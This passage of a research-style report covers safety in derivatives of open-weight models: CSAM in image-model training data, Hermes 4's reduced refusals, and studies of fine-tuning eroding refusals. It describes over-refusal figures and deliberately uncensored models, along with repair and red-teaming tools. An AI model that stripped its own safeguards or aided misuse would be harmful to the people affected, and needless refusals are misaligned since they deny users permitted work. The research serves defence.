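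LAION, the non-profit organisation behind the dataset, later removed the links that researchers had identified and published a cleaned version. The cleaned version helps anyone training a new model but doesn't change the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, therefore asked for "tainted models" to be withdrawn as the next step. Retraining on the cleaned data might not have been enough either, because a developer would have to consider the whole mix of training data. According to the Stanford paper, as quoted by 404 Media, the illegal images probably influenced what models produce, but models can also combine what they learn from separate, legal images.

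*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) found that many older image models trained without such filtering were still easy to obtain. The Internet Watch Foundation found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, though that count doesn't show which models made the images.

McDowell (2026), in *Our Approach to Child Safety*, describes Runway's safety work on its current products. The company filters its training data, red-teams new models and scans what users upload. In 2025 it sent 516 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation cases. But the scanning and reporting happen on Runway's servers, so they can't protect anyone from misuse of the model the company abandoned.

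### The Open Model Initiative

Stability AI's next dispute with its users was over Stable Diffusion 3, for which it introduced monthly fees and limits on use, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Civitai, Comfy Org and the software company Invoke responded by forming the Open Model Initiative, which joined the Linux Foundation in August 2024 (Linux Foundation, 2024). They planned to train their own new models.

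This meant they could filter abuse images out of the data before training began, which nobody can do with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The Linux Foundation promised "ethical" models, and LF AI & Data, its branch for AI projects, listed shared standards for describing models among the initiative's goals. But the founders' most specific promise was that the licence would be irrevocable, free of recurring costs and without "deletion clauses", which can oblige users to destroy their copies.

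That promise protects users from a repeat of what Stability AI did, but it also means the initiative couldn't use the licence to make people delete a model it had published if it later discovered abuse images in the training data.

The founders' safety record was mixed. Civitai had signed up to principles drawn up by the child-protection organisation Thorn, banned exploitative material and given users a way to report it. But Thorn found that Civitai had yet to start checking models before hosting them, assess those it already hosted, or add child-safety information to their descriptions. An early announcement named LAION as a member of the initiative, although the Linux Foundation did not list it among the founders.

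According to RTInsights' *Linux Foundation Adopts Open Model Initiative to Preserve Open-Source AI* (October 2024), an early version of the first model was expected by the end of the year. The founders had settled the licence before they had a model to release under it. The initiative therefore offers a plan for rebuilding safety work but doesn't show that such a plan succeeds.

### NVIDIA's Llama-based models

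NVIDIA and Nous Research built ordinary derivatives of Llama in 2025, when Meta was still publishing the line, which it has since dropped.

*Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes how NVIDIA adapted Llama 3.1 to make faster models that could reason through hard problems. For the largest version, Ultra, NVIDIA removed or shrank parts of the network, reducing it from 405 billion parameters to 253 billion. It then trained the model to recover the lost quality and taught it to reason, partly from answers generated by the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. One stage of reinforcement learning for Ultra took about 140,000 hours on H100 processors, which few volunteer groups could afford.

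The two larger models started from versions that Meta had already trained as assistants, so they inherited some of Meta's safety training, though each later change could have weakened it. NVIDIA drew on public datasets to add 31,426 safety examples to a training set of about 33 million. That is 0.1% of the total, compared with about 12% for Ai2's Tülu 3. The percentages exaggerate the difference, because two thirds of NVIDIA's examples were about mathematics. Tülu 3's training set had about three and a half times as many safety examples as NVIDIA's.

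NVIDIA also published the data it used for this later training, so other developers can inspect or reuse the safety examples. But the report's benchmarks cover mathematics, science, coding, tool use, following instructions and conversation, with no test of refusals, so readers can't tell how well the safety training worked.

After its reasoning training, NVIDIA's 49-billion-parameter version scored 81.9% on a test of following precise instructions, compared with 92.1% for the Llama model it came from. NVIDIA noticed the drop and ran extra training in this skill, which raised the score to 89.2%. None of the published tests would have caught a drop of the same size in refusals, though NVIDIA may have run safety tests that it left out of the report.

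NVIDIA has since moved to its own architecture, first with *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) and then with *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). The Nano 2 report cites a public collection of safety examples from the company Gretel, so NVIDIA probably kept using outsiders' safety data after it stopped using Llama's weights.

### Hermes 4

Nous Research published Hermes 4 in August 2025 with different aims. In *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) call their models "neutrally-aligned". They built the two larger models on Llama 3.1 and the smallest on Alibaba's Qwen3, using about five million training examples, mostly new synthetic data. Training the 405-billion-parameter model took 71,616 processor-hours on Nvidia B200s. At three dollars per processor-hour, that would cost about $215,000, not counting the work of making the data. Several companies donated computing time for other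 parts of the project.

To measure refusals, Nous wrote 166 prompts in 32 categories that leading models usually refuse. Nous used Anthropic's Sonnet 4 to classify each answer as a refusal or not. A model scores points for answering, except in three categories where it scores points for refusing: harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm. The table shows average scores over five runs.

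| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B | 57.1 | 43.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | – | 21.7 |
| Cogito 405B | 15.4 | 12.1 |
| Hermes 4 14B | 74.3 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 42.2 | 23.4 |

Llama 3.1 has no reasoning mode, so the fairest comparison uses the largest Hermes's score without reasoning, which was 43.2, about twice Llama's 21.7. The smallest Hermes also scored well above Qwen3. Scores rose on both model lines, so Nous's training almost certainly caused the increase, which Nous presented as an achievement.

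A single score can't show whether Hermes kept its refusals in the three protected categories, because a model that answered every prompt would still score about 91 if all the categories were the same size. But Teknium and colleagues published every answer their models gave, so anyone can check those categories separately. Their main results include no test of jailbreaks or of dangerous knowledge, and they don't discuss repairing known faults in Llama's refusals.

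Nous could carry on after Meta's decision to close Llama, because it had already shown that its method works on Qwen. But anyone who wants the 405-billion-parameter Hermes repaired now has to rely on Nous or do the work themselves.

### The case for fewer refusals, and the reply

Nous criticizes other models for what it calls "policy rigidity". Teknium and colleagues found that many models stressed their developer's rules even when a prompt was clearly fiction. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 often interrupted a role-play to say they were AI systems, while Hermes 4 usually stayed in character. Hermes 4 also responded more strongly to instructions in the system prompt, which gives whoever runs the model more control over its behavior.

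There is a good argument for leaving that choice to users. Refusals can stop a novelist from writing a convincing villain or a security team from investigating an attack. Someone who runs a model privately can judge the purpose of a request better than a developer who has never met them. An operator who serves the public can add a guard model.

Original developers also change how often their models refuse. *OR-Bench* (2024), an early benchmark of over-refusal, included a set of toxic prompts to catch models that avoid over-refusal by answering everything. Meta's Llama 2 70B accepted 0.3% of the toxic prompts, while Llama 3.1 70B accepted 30.0%. Because Meta itself changed how much its models refuse, a fork that refuses less than its original isn't departing from a fixed standard.

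The reply is that models also affect people who don't use them, such as someone whose photograph is turned into a sexual image and who had no say in how the model was set up. Kamachee and colleagues also argue that safeguards reduce harm even if a determined person can get past them, because many people give up when something takes skill or time.

As historical evidence, Kamachee and colleagues compare Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022 and kept on its own servers. OpenAI filtered the training data, screened prompts and images, and suspended suspicious users. Researchers still got some sexual images out of DALL-E 2, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people widely used it to make such images of particular individuals. Derivatives of Stable Diffusion became common tools for making them. The comparison supports safeguards in general,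 but it can't show how much a refusal policy in an open model would achieve, because OpenAI also controlled the servers.

They found a similar concentration among newer video generators. Two model families accounted for about 86% of model mentions in the adult Reddit communities they searched, compared with about 40% in the general ones. If misuse depends on a few models, their developers' choices could make a difference. But people may prefer those models for their quality, and some would switch to the next best if those models became harder to misuse.

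In text models, the case for fewer refusals is strongest for fiction, opinions and information that is easy to find elsewhere. It is much weaker when the people harmed never chose to use the model. Nous seems to accept this in part, since its test rewards refusals in three categories. If Nous published separate scores for those categories, users could see whether it had loosened only the refusals it meant to.

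### Money, responsibility and reputation

Rebuilding safety work seems to require a sponsor who can pay for training, but having one doesn't determine what the new policy will be. NVIDIA and Nous could both afford to retrain a very large model, but NVIDIA added new safety examples while Nous chose to reduce refusals. The people who re-uploaded WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 apparently did no new training, so the models kept whatever faults they had.

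Having an identifiable company in charge also helps because outsiders know whom to pressure. Journalists could question Runway and Civitai, but they could do little about an anonymous uploader. Payment companies have more power than journalists. In 2025 they pressed Civitai into banning models that imitate real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users then moved more than 5,000 of those models to Hugging Face, so pressure on one company solved only part of the problem.

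The best predictor of whether anyone will do safety work may be whether a company has a product that a scandal could hurt. OctoAI arranged a test because it wanted businesses to trust the models it hosted, and Runway could lose customers if people misuse its current tools. But a company can often protect its reputation more cheaply by withdrawing a model than by testing and repairing it. Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 within hours of publishing it, and Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5 after almost two years.

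Concern for reputation can also lead a developer to make its models refuse less, depending on what its customers would complain about. Nous appeals to people who find other models too restrictive, and some of them would leave if its Hermes models began refusing more.

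## How much safety training survives in derivatives

Nous Research wanted its Hermes models to refuse less. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own support tickets usually doesn't want that, but the model may start answering harmful requests anyway. Researchers have tested several hundred fine-tuned models. Some lost most of their refusals, many hardly changed, and a few became safer.

### Why harmless examples can weaken refusals

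Each fine-tuning example consists of a prompt x and a good answer y. Training adjusts the weights θ to make the good answers more probable, which means minimising the loss

L(θ) = − average of log p(y | x; θ)

over all the new examples. If none of them is a harmful request, the loss doesn't depend on whether the model still refuses such requests. But refusals rely on the same weights as everything else. A change that makes the model better at support tickets can therefore weaken its refusals, and nothing in the training pushes them back.

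According to Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning a model on about 100 harmful examples could break its safeguards. More surprisingly, so could fine-tuning it on Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions with answers from an OpenAI model. Qi's team also compiled HEx-PHI, a test of 330 harmful requests in eleven categories, which many later researchers have used.

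Hsiung and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning weakens refusals most when its data resembles the examples that taught the model to refuse. Developers seldom publish those examples, so the team made its own from Llama 2's answers to 7,774 harmful prompts. It ranked the answers by how similar a model's internal representations of them were to those of the fine-tuning data, then used the 5,000 most similar to teach one model to refuse and the 5,000 least similar to teach another. Before fine-tuning, both models gave harmful answers to about 7% of the test prompts. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the first did so for 44.7% and the second for 39.7%.

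Similarity therefore explains five points of a rise of more than thirty. The paper's headline difference of about ten points matches a version of the experiment in which the team also mixed safety examples into the Alpaca data. The quantity of safety data seems to matter more, because a model that learned from all 7,774 examples ended at 32.3%. Hsiung and colleagues advise developers to keep their safety data confidential so that attackers can't search for similar examples. That would also stop a fork's maintainers from reusing the data, which seems a serious drawback given the modest effect of similarity.

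Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, looked for where in the network refusals fail. They gave Llama 3.1 8B extra refusal training, then fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples. At each layer, they compared the strength of words that begin a refusal with the strength of words that begin a helpful answer. After fine-tuning, the refusal words still gained strength in the later layers, but the helpful words now overtook them. Copying the safety-trained model's final-layer activity into the fine-tuned model at the first word of the answer restored 96.9% of the refusal words' original lead.

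The fine-tuned model still processes harmful requests differently from harmless ones, but that difference no longer determines its answer. Guo and colleagues call this a failure of routing. They also measured how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. In the last layer, this sensitivity rose by a factor of about 11 after fine-tuning, compared with a factor of 1.2 for the same measure on science questions.

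Choosing the fine-tuning examples carefully helps a little. Guo and colleagues picked 100 Alpaca examples whose effect on the weights conflicted least with the safety training. After training on them, Llama answered 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples.

### Full fine-tuning and adapters

The damage depends heavily on how many weights the training can change. Full fine-tuning changes all of them, while LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, trains only a small set of extra weights. Guo and colleagues tried both methods with Alpaca. The table shows the share of HEx-PHI requests each model answered (lower is safer) and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

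| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful requests answered | Llama 3.1 8B: MMLU | Qwen2.5 7B: harmful requests answered | Qwen2.5 7B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (as published) | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| Full, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| Full, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

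The figures for full fine-tuning probably overstate what happens to most derivatives. The training was evidently too aggressive for Llama, which scored 28% on MMLU, barely better than guessing on four-option questions. Nobody would knowingly use a model in that state. The LoRA model trained on 5,000 examples is more worrying because it answered nearly half of the harmful requests but lost only about three points on MMLU, so it would seem normal to its maker.

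A larger study found much milder effects. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) made 264 variants of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by training them on ordinary conversations with four adapter-style methods. They discarded 29 variants that no longer worked properly. The other 235 scored an average of 2.58 points lower out of 100 on HEx-PHI than the models they came from. That drop was not statistically significant, and Google's Gemma was the only one of the four models to decline significantly.

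The average combines changes in both directions. Refusals of requests involving child abuse, fraud, adult content and privacy violations weakened, while refusals to write malware became more common. The method also mattered, with LoRA preserving safety better than techniques that train an invisible prompt and attach it to the user's text.

People rarely use the riskier methods to make adapters, which is fairly reassuring. Taraghi and colleagues examined the settings of 49,982 adapters on Hugging Face and found that 96% used LoRA. But more than half of the derivatives of Meta's models are listed as fine-tuned models rather than adapters. Some of those are probably adapters that people merged into the original weights, but others must be full fine-tunes.

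Even LoRA can seriously weaken safety training. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) safety-trained the base version of Llama 2 7B, then used LoRA to train it on other tasks. The model then answered 66.0% of harmful requests when the task was solving maths problems, 46.4% when it was code, and 6.2% when it was classifying film reviews. Taraghi and colleagues also trained some variants on code, but found no significant difference in safety between those and the conversational ones. The results may differ because Alssum's model learned to refuse from only 10,000 examples, half of which were harmless requests that it was meant to answer normally. The companies' own safety training is probably more thorough and harder to undo.

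Small differences may also be due to chance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes tests on 150 checkpoints made from two models. Even with identical data and settings, changing the random seed used in training changed how harmful the resulting model was, often substantially. So did changing how much randomness the testers allowed in the model's answers. A maintainer who sees refusals fall by three points after one round of training should repeat the test before looking for a cause.

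### An audit of public derivatives

Guo, Taraghi, Alssum and their colleagues all tested models they had fine-tuned themselves, but in *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested derivatives that other people had published.

Han and Takahashi started with the four small models that had the most fine-tuned versions in a January 2026 snapshot of Hugging Face, 2,688 derivatives in total. A keyword search narrowed these to 1,298 whose descriptions mentioned fine-tuning or safety, and a language model then checked whether each description covered the task, training method, data and any safety measures. From the better-documented derivatives, they chose a varied group by hand. Their main test used eight variants of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and four of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B.

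The audit used 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts, grouped into four measures:

- **Safety** (five benchmarks): how often the model avoids helping with harmful requests.
- **Cyber misuse** (five): the same for help with hacking.
- **Harmless requests** (three): how often the model accepts requests that only look dangerous.
- **General ability** (two): knowledge and reasoning.

About 60% of the prompts went into building a repair patch, so the published scores come from the other 40%. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The table shows how far each Llama variant differed from the official instruct version, which Meta had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The last three rows are averages, two of which leave out some models.

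| Llama-3.2-1B variant | Safety | Cyber misuse | Harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's raw base model | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 | −13.5 |
| Assistant trained on content-safety data | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Function calling | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| Code assistant | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| Cyber-threat assessment | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| Refusals deliberately removed | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
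| API calls | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Step-by-step assistant | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| **Average of all eight** | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
| **Without the raw base model** | −3.1 | −0.6 | +2.4 | −9.0 |
| **Without three models (see below)** | −0.9 | +5.6 | +1.0 | −7.6 |

Han and Takahashi report the first of these averages as the loss from fine-tuning. But that average includes the raw base model, which never had the instruct version's safety training because Meta made it before that training. Without the base model, the average loss is 3.1 points on safety and almost nothing on cyber misuse.

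The average should probably exclude two more models, the content-safety and code assistants. Han and Takahashi measured how far each variant's weights differed from the instruct model's at one layer. These two each differed by 18.3%, exactly as much as the raw base model, so their makers most likely started from the raw model. The other five variants differed by less than 4%. They lost 0.9 points on safety and gained 5.6 on cyber misuse, so Meta's safety training seems to have survived rather well in them.

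The content-safety assistant scored 14 points below Meta's model even though its maker had used a safety dataset from NVIDIA. Ai2 showed with Tülu 3 that outsiders can build safety training on a raw Llama model, but adding a safety dataset apparently doesn't guarantee success.

### Qwen and the larger models

The four Qwen3-1.7B derivatives scored an average of 0.7 points higher on safety than the official model, although one coding model scored 13.5 points lower. But they accepted fewer harmless requests, with an average drop of 20.1 points. The variant that gained most on safety, 18.5 points, also had the largest drop on harmless requests, 29.7 points. It had become more reluctant in general, which can't be seen from its safety score alone.

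Han and Takahashi also tested four derivatives each of two larger models. On average, the Llama-3.1-8B group scored 1.4 points better than the original on safety and 8.4 points worse on cyber misuse. The Qwen3.5-27B group lost 2.3 points on safety and stayed level on cyber misuse. Again, individual models varied much more than the averages. A Llama model for programming puzzles lost 13.3 points on safety and 14.9 on cyber misuse, while a guard model based on the same Llama gained about ten points or more on both.

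### How far to trust the audit

Twenty derivatives can't show what share of the many thousands on Hugging Face have lost their refusals. Han and Takahashi preferred models with good descriptions and deliberately included some unsafe ones, and they say their averages are not estimates for the whole site.

The scoring is a bigger problem. Three language models judged each answer, usually by choosing one of two labels, and the majority decided. On a set of 275,966 answers, all three agreed only 22.4% of the time, less often than three tossed coins would land the same way (25%). The judges must have been applying very different standards. One answer that opened with "I'm sorry but I cannot assist on this topic" counted as a successful attack, though the rest of it may have been more helpful. Another AI judge agreed with the majority on 79% of answers to one safety benchmark but only 53% on one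 of the cyber benchmarks.

Every model also received the same instructions to refuse unsafe requests. This makes the comparison fair, but a derivative whose own refusals had weakened could still do well because of the instructions. People who run such a derivative without those instructions may see worse behaviour.

Differences of two or three points in this audit therefore mean little, but the losses of more than ten points are good evidence that some public derivatives are much less safe than the models they came from. For this reason, a maintainer should test each derivative separately.

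### Models uncensored on purpose

Some people publish derivatives because these models refuse fewer requests. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counts 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, or about 1.7%. The number released each month grew from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The count is broad enough to include Mistral's original 7-billion-parameter model, which came without safety training and is the most downloaded entry, with 20 million downloads.

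10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) uses a narrower definition that includes only models whose safeguards were intentionally weakened. It covers 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies of them from January 2024 to March 2026. Makers published about 89 new originals a month until November 2025, and about 338 a month after new software made the process easier. Llama and Qwen each account for roughly 30% of the models. Llama's share shows that people still strip safeguards from a model line after its developer has abandoned it.

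The compressed copies make these models hard to withdraw. They mostly come from people who didn't make the originals, so if Hugging Face deletes an original, its copies stay up under other names, much as WizardLM-2 did after Microsoft deleted it. But three accounts produced 52% of the copies, so the site could remove a large share by acting against a few accounts. One of the three has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data.

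10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend one of these models. It classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or writing malware. The rest could have legitimate uses, and the largest group was general chatbots. GitHub shows only what developers choose to publish, so these counts may be a poor guide to private use.

Despite their labels, it is unclear how much these models still refuse. Venice.ai, which sells access to uncensored models, reports a 2.2% refusal rate for one it commissioned. Han and Takahashi cite earlier experiments in which Qwen chat models with their refusals removed answered up to about 80% of harmful requests. But in their own audit, a Llama-3.2-1B variant with its refusals removed lost only 1.9 points on safety, and a Llama-3.1-8B variant sold as "uncensored" scored 3.8 points higher than Meta's model.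 The makers of these two variants may have removed the refusals poorly, or the audit's shared safety instructions and unreliable judges may have hidden the effect.

### Repairing a derivative afterwards

Guo and colleagues found that refusals were easy to restore after fine-tuning, as would be expected if fine-tuning leaves most of what the model learned about harmful requests in place. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring the share of harmful requests answered back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000, fifty were enough. Making each answer begin with an apology also restored many refusals without any further training, cutting the share of harmful requests answered from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of Llama.

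The repair usually reduced general ability only slightly, although one version lost about eleven points on a reading test. The main results don't show whether the repaired models also refused harmless requests more often. A model could easily learn from ten examples to refuse anything that looks suspicious, so a maintainer who tries this repair should check for this.

Han and Takahashi designed a repair that requires no training of the derivative. They feed harmful and harmless prompts to the official instruct model and compute the average difference in its internal activity between the two sets. They use this difference to make a small file that strengthens refusals when an operator loads it alongside a derivative. For a model with one or two billion parameters, the calculation takes a minute or two on a single older graphics card. The same file works for any derivative of the same original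 model, and the operator can remove it at any time.

This would work well for a model line that has closed, because a fork's maintainers would need only the last official model, which they already have, and none of the developer's safety data. The results below are average changes after applying the patch.

| Derivatives of | Safety | Cyber misuse | Harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
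| Llama-3.2-1B | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

On the smallest Llama, the patched derivatives scored higher on safety than Meta's own instruct model. But three of the eight had a worse average across all four measures after patching. Side effects also grew with model size, and on the 27-billion-parameter model the losses on harmless requests and general ability slightly outweighed the gains.

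The gain of 8.5 points depends on the judges. Han and Takahashi set aside two of the Llama variants and rescored the answers with each judge alone. The improvement was 12.1 points with one judge, and there was none with the other two. The patch also came from the same benchmarks as the test prompts, so it may work less well on unfamiliar requests. Nobody tested it against jailbreaks designed to break it.

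The rival method RESTA adds the difference between a safe and an unsafe version of a model to the derivative's weights. It regained 5.9 points on safety and slightly raised the small Llama derivatives' acceptance of harmless requests. It improved the average over all four measures as much as Han and Takahashi's patch did. SafetyLock, another rival, adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs. It regained 5.8 points on safety but lowered acceptance of harmless requests by 13.8 points. RESTA looks like the better choice for an operator worried about over-refusal.

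### Keeping refusals during fine-tuning

A derivative's maker can also prevent the damage. A network forgets old skills when it learns new ones, and machine-learning researchers have developed "continual learning" methods to limit this. Alssum and colleagues treated refusing as the old skill and tested six of these methods on Llama 2 7B. The table shows most of their results after training on maths problems.

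| Method | How it protects refusals | Harmful requests answered | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Not at all | 66.0% | 24.8% |
| EWC | Penalises changes to the weights that matter most for safety | 44.8% | 23.8% |
| MagMax | Merges the weights from safety training and maths training | 16.0% | 22.8% |
| LwF | Keeps internal activity on the maths data close to the safe model's | 2.7% | 20.4% |
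| A-GEM | Corrects any update that would worsen stored safety examples | 0.9% | 22.6% |
| DER | Replays stored safety examples along with the safe model's original scores | 0.5% | 22.0% |

Alssum and colleagues recommend DER. Before fine-tuning, it stores some harmful prompts x together with z, the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next word. The training then minimises

loss on the new examples + λ × average of ‖f(x) − z‖²

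where f(x) stands for the current model's scores and λ sets how much weight refusals get. The second term grows whenever the model drifts away from its original answers to harmful prompts, so the training has a reason to preserve them. In these tests the store held only 250 prompts for 5,000 maths problems.

DER lowered maths accuracy by about three percentage points, so the model solved about a ninth fewer problems. It also made the model more cautious. In a harder test, where a tenth of the training data was harmful, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. The LwF model refused only 3.0% of them, and LwF needs no safety examples. But when the harmful share rose to a fifth, the LwF model answered 55.6% of harmful requests, compared with 3.5% for the DER model.

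Alssum and colleagues had in mind a company that fine-tunes models for its customers and controls the whole process. The maker of an open-weight derivative could do the same voluntarily. Anyone with the original weights can record the original model's scores, and the prompts are public because Alssum's team took them from Ai2's WildJailbreak collection. A simpler option is to mix some refusals into the new training data. When a tenth of the maths data was harmful, mixing in refusals held the share of harmful requests the model answered to 5.8%, compared with 76.7% for ordinary fine-tuning.

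### Training meant to resist tampering

None of these methods restrains someone who wants a model without refusals, because that person can skip them. Only the original developer can prepare for this, and it has to do so before publishing the weights, by making the safeguards harder to remove.

Alssum and colleagues describe several attempts to make safety training resist harmful fine-tuning. TAR and Booster simulate harmful fine-tuning during safety training and adjust the model's weights to counteract it. RepNoise trains the model on harmful data with added noise to make later harmful training less effective. The developer has to pay for the additional computing, and outsiders who take over an existing Llama or Qwen model get whatever resistance it had at release. Strong resistance to harmful retraining might also make the model harder for them to retrain for good reasons.

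Additional refusal training is not a substitute for tamper resistance. Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on 10,000 additional refusals, after which it answered none of the harmful test requests. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, it answered 59.6% of them. With only 256 additional refusals, it answered 85.7% after fine-tuning, which was worse than the result for Meta's unmodified model. Hsiung and colleagues conclude from earlier research that a determined person can nearly always break safeguards by fine-tuning. Tamper resistance may still be worthwhile if it makes this slow or expensive, but few developers report testing for it.

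### What derivative makers do

Han and Takahashi's survey of model descriptions is the best indication of how many derivative makers do safety work. Descriptions mentioned safety measures or intentions for 147 of the 2,688 derivatives of four small models (5.5%) and 324 of the 3,353 derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B (9.7%). These figures overstate how many makers do safety work, because descriptions that advertised the removal of refusals also counted as mentioning safety.

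The language model that read the descriptions will have made mistakes, and some makers may test their models without saying so, though it is unlikely that many hobbyists do. Some large companies do work on safety. NVIDIA, for example, added safety examples to the training data for its Llama-based models. Hardly anyone can be using Han and Takahashi's patch yet, since they plan to publish their code only after the paper is accepted. They also want to review the patch files for misuse before releasing them, because someone could adapt them to weaken refusals.

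Prevention takes little time and money compared with the rest of a fine-tuning project. A few hundred safety examples add little to a training run, and testing on HEx-PHI takes 330 prompts. Makers probably skip these steps because most of them don't know that harmless training can affect refusals, or don't think it matters for their purpose. Someone who publishes a model for solving programming puzzles may not expect anyone to ask it about nerve agents.

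Users can't rely on the descriptions that do mention safety. In the Llama-3.2-1B group, one assistant's description mentioned content safety, but the assistant scored 14 points below Meta's model on safety. The step-by-step assistant scored 6 points above Meta's model, though its description had no safety note.

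## Who can red-team and evaluate a fork

A derivative's description is a poor guide to its safety, so somebody has to test the model itself. A volunteer with one good computer can run a list of harmful requests through it overnight. Finding new ways to break the model usually takes specialists, and testing whether it could help someone make a weapon may take a government laboratory.

### Four levels of testing

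| Level | What it needs | Example | Can a volunteer fork do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmarks | A computer, for hours or days | Ten attempts at a simulated cyberattack, for $12 to $460 in model fees | Yes, with public tests |
| Expert red-teaming | Paid specialists, for weeks | One specialist spending three weeks on Anthropic's monitoring systems | With a sponsor |
| Studies of dangerous capability | Hazardous material, controlled access, sometimes human participants | Meta's 44 chemical and biological weapons tasks | Hardly ever |
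| Monitoring of real use | The logs of a hosted service | Meta's monitoring of people who use Meta AI | Only if it hosts the model |

An automated benchmark is an evaluation that a program scores, so a fork's maintainers can repeat it after each round of training. Running it the same way each time is difficult. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) introduced its draft guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which says that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". In Mozilla's survey, 18% of developers named evaluating or comparing models as a challenge.

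Expert red-teaming costs more because people have to invent the attacks. One staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. HandshakeAI's testers spent about 149 hours on Muse Spark. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would cost roughly $15,000, which a company that depends on a fork could pay but most hobbyists could not. Skilled volunteers find jailbreaks for free, but a fork's maintainers can't count on them to test every release.

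Studies of dangerous capability examine what a model could help someone do if it didn't refuse. Some measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. These require recruiting participants and supervising what they learn. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, is taking comments until February 2027 on draft practices for such studies. OpenAI arranged for outside groups to assess GPT-5 on tasks that included planning laboratory work and offensive hacking. If a fork hasn't learned anything new, its maintainers can rely on a study of the original model, provided that the original developer tested a version without refusals and published the result.

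Monitoring depends on who runs the servers. Someone who runs a model at home leaves no record that others can read. The first finding listed by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) is that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models but that much of this use is hard to track. The maintainers of a fork could ask hosting companies to pass on the attacks they see. Otherwise, the maintainers have to wait for users to report faults.

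### The shared tools

Maintainers can use existing testing software instead of writing their own. Six widely used tools are at least partly free, and most come from organisations with no stake in any particular fork.

| Tool | Who maintains and pays for it | What a fork can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Language Model Evaluation Harness | EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that relies on grants, donations and outside contributors | Standard benchmarks |
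| Inspect | The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), with public money | Benchmarks, and tests of models that use tools |
| AILuminate | MLCommons, a consortium with technology companies among its members | Safety grades across twelve kinds of hazard |
| CyberSecEval | Meta | Insecure code and help with hacking |
| garak | NVIDIA | Scanning for known weaknesses |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Attacks that unfold over several turns |

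EleutherAI's evaluation harness gives every model the same questions in the same format. For a multiple-choice question x, it usually computes log p(y | x), the log-probability the model assigns to each option y, instead of asking the model to name an answer. It then picks the option with the highest value. Anyone with the weights can compute these probabilities, but many hosted services don't reveal them.

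Inspect is more useful for testing agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out a task over many steps. CAISI ran its agent tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro with an agent that comes with Inspect, so a fork's maintainers can start with the same software as two governments. They would still need the test tasks, and some of the best ones are private.

MLCommons also keeps some of the prompts in its AILuminate test private, so that developers can't train a model on them. A fork's developers can practise on the public prompts but need MLCommons to run the private ones.

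The red-teaming tools garak and PyRIT automate work that testers would otherwise do by hand. garak sends a model batches of known attacks and runs detectors over the answers. PyRIT can use a second model as the attacker, which revises its next message after each refusal. Neither tool replaces a specialist, because garak is limited to known attacks and PyRIT needs a person to set the goals and check the scoring.

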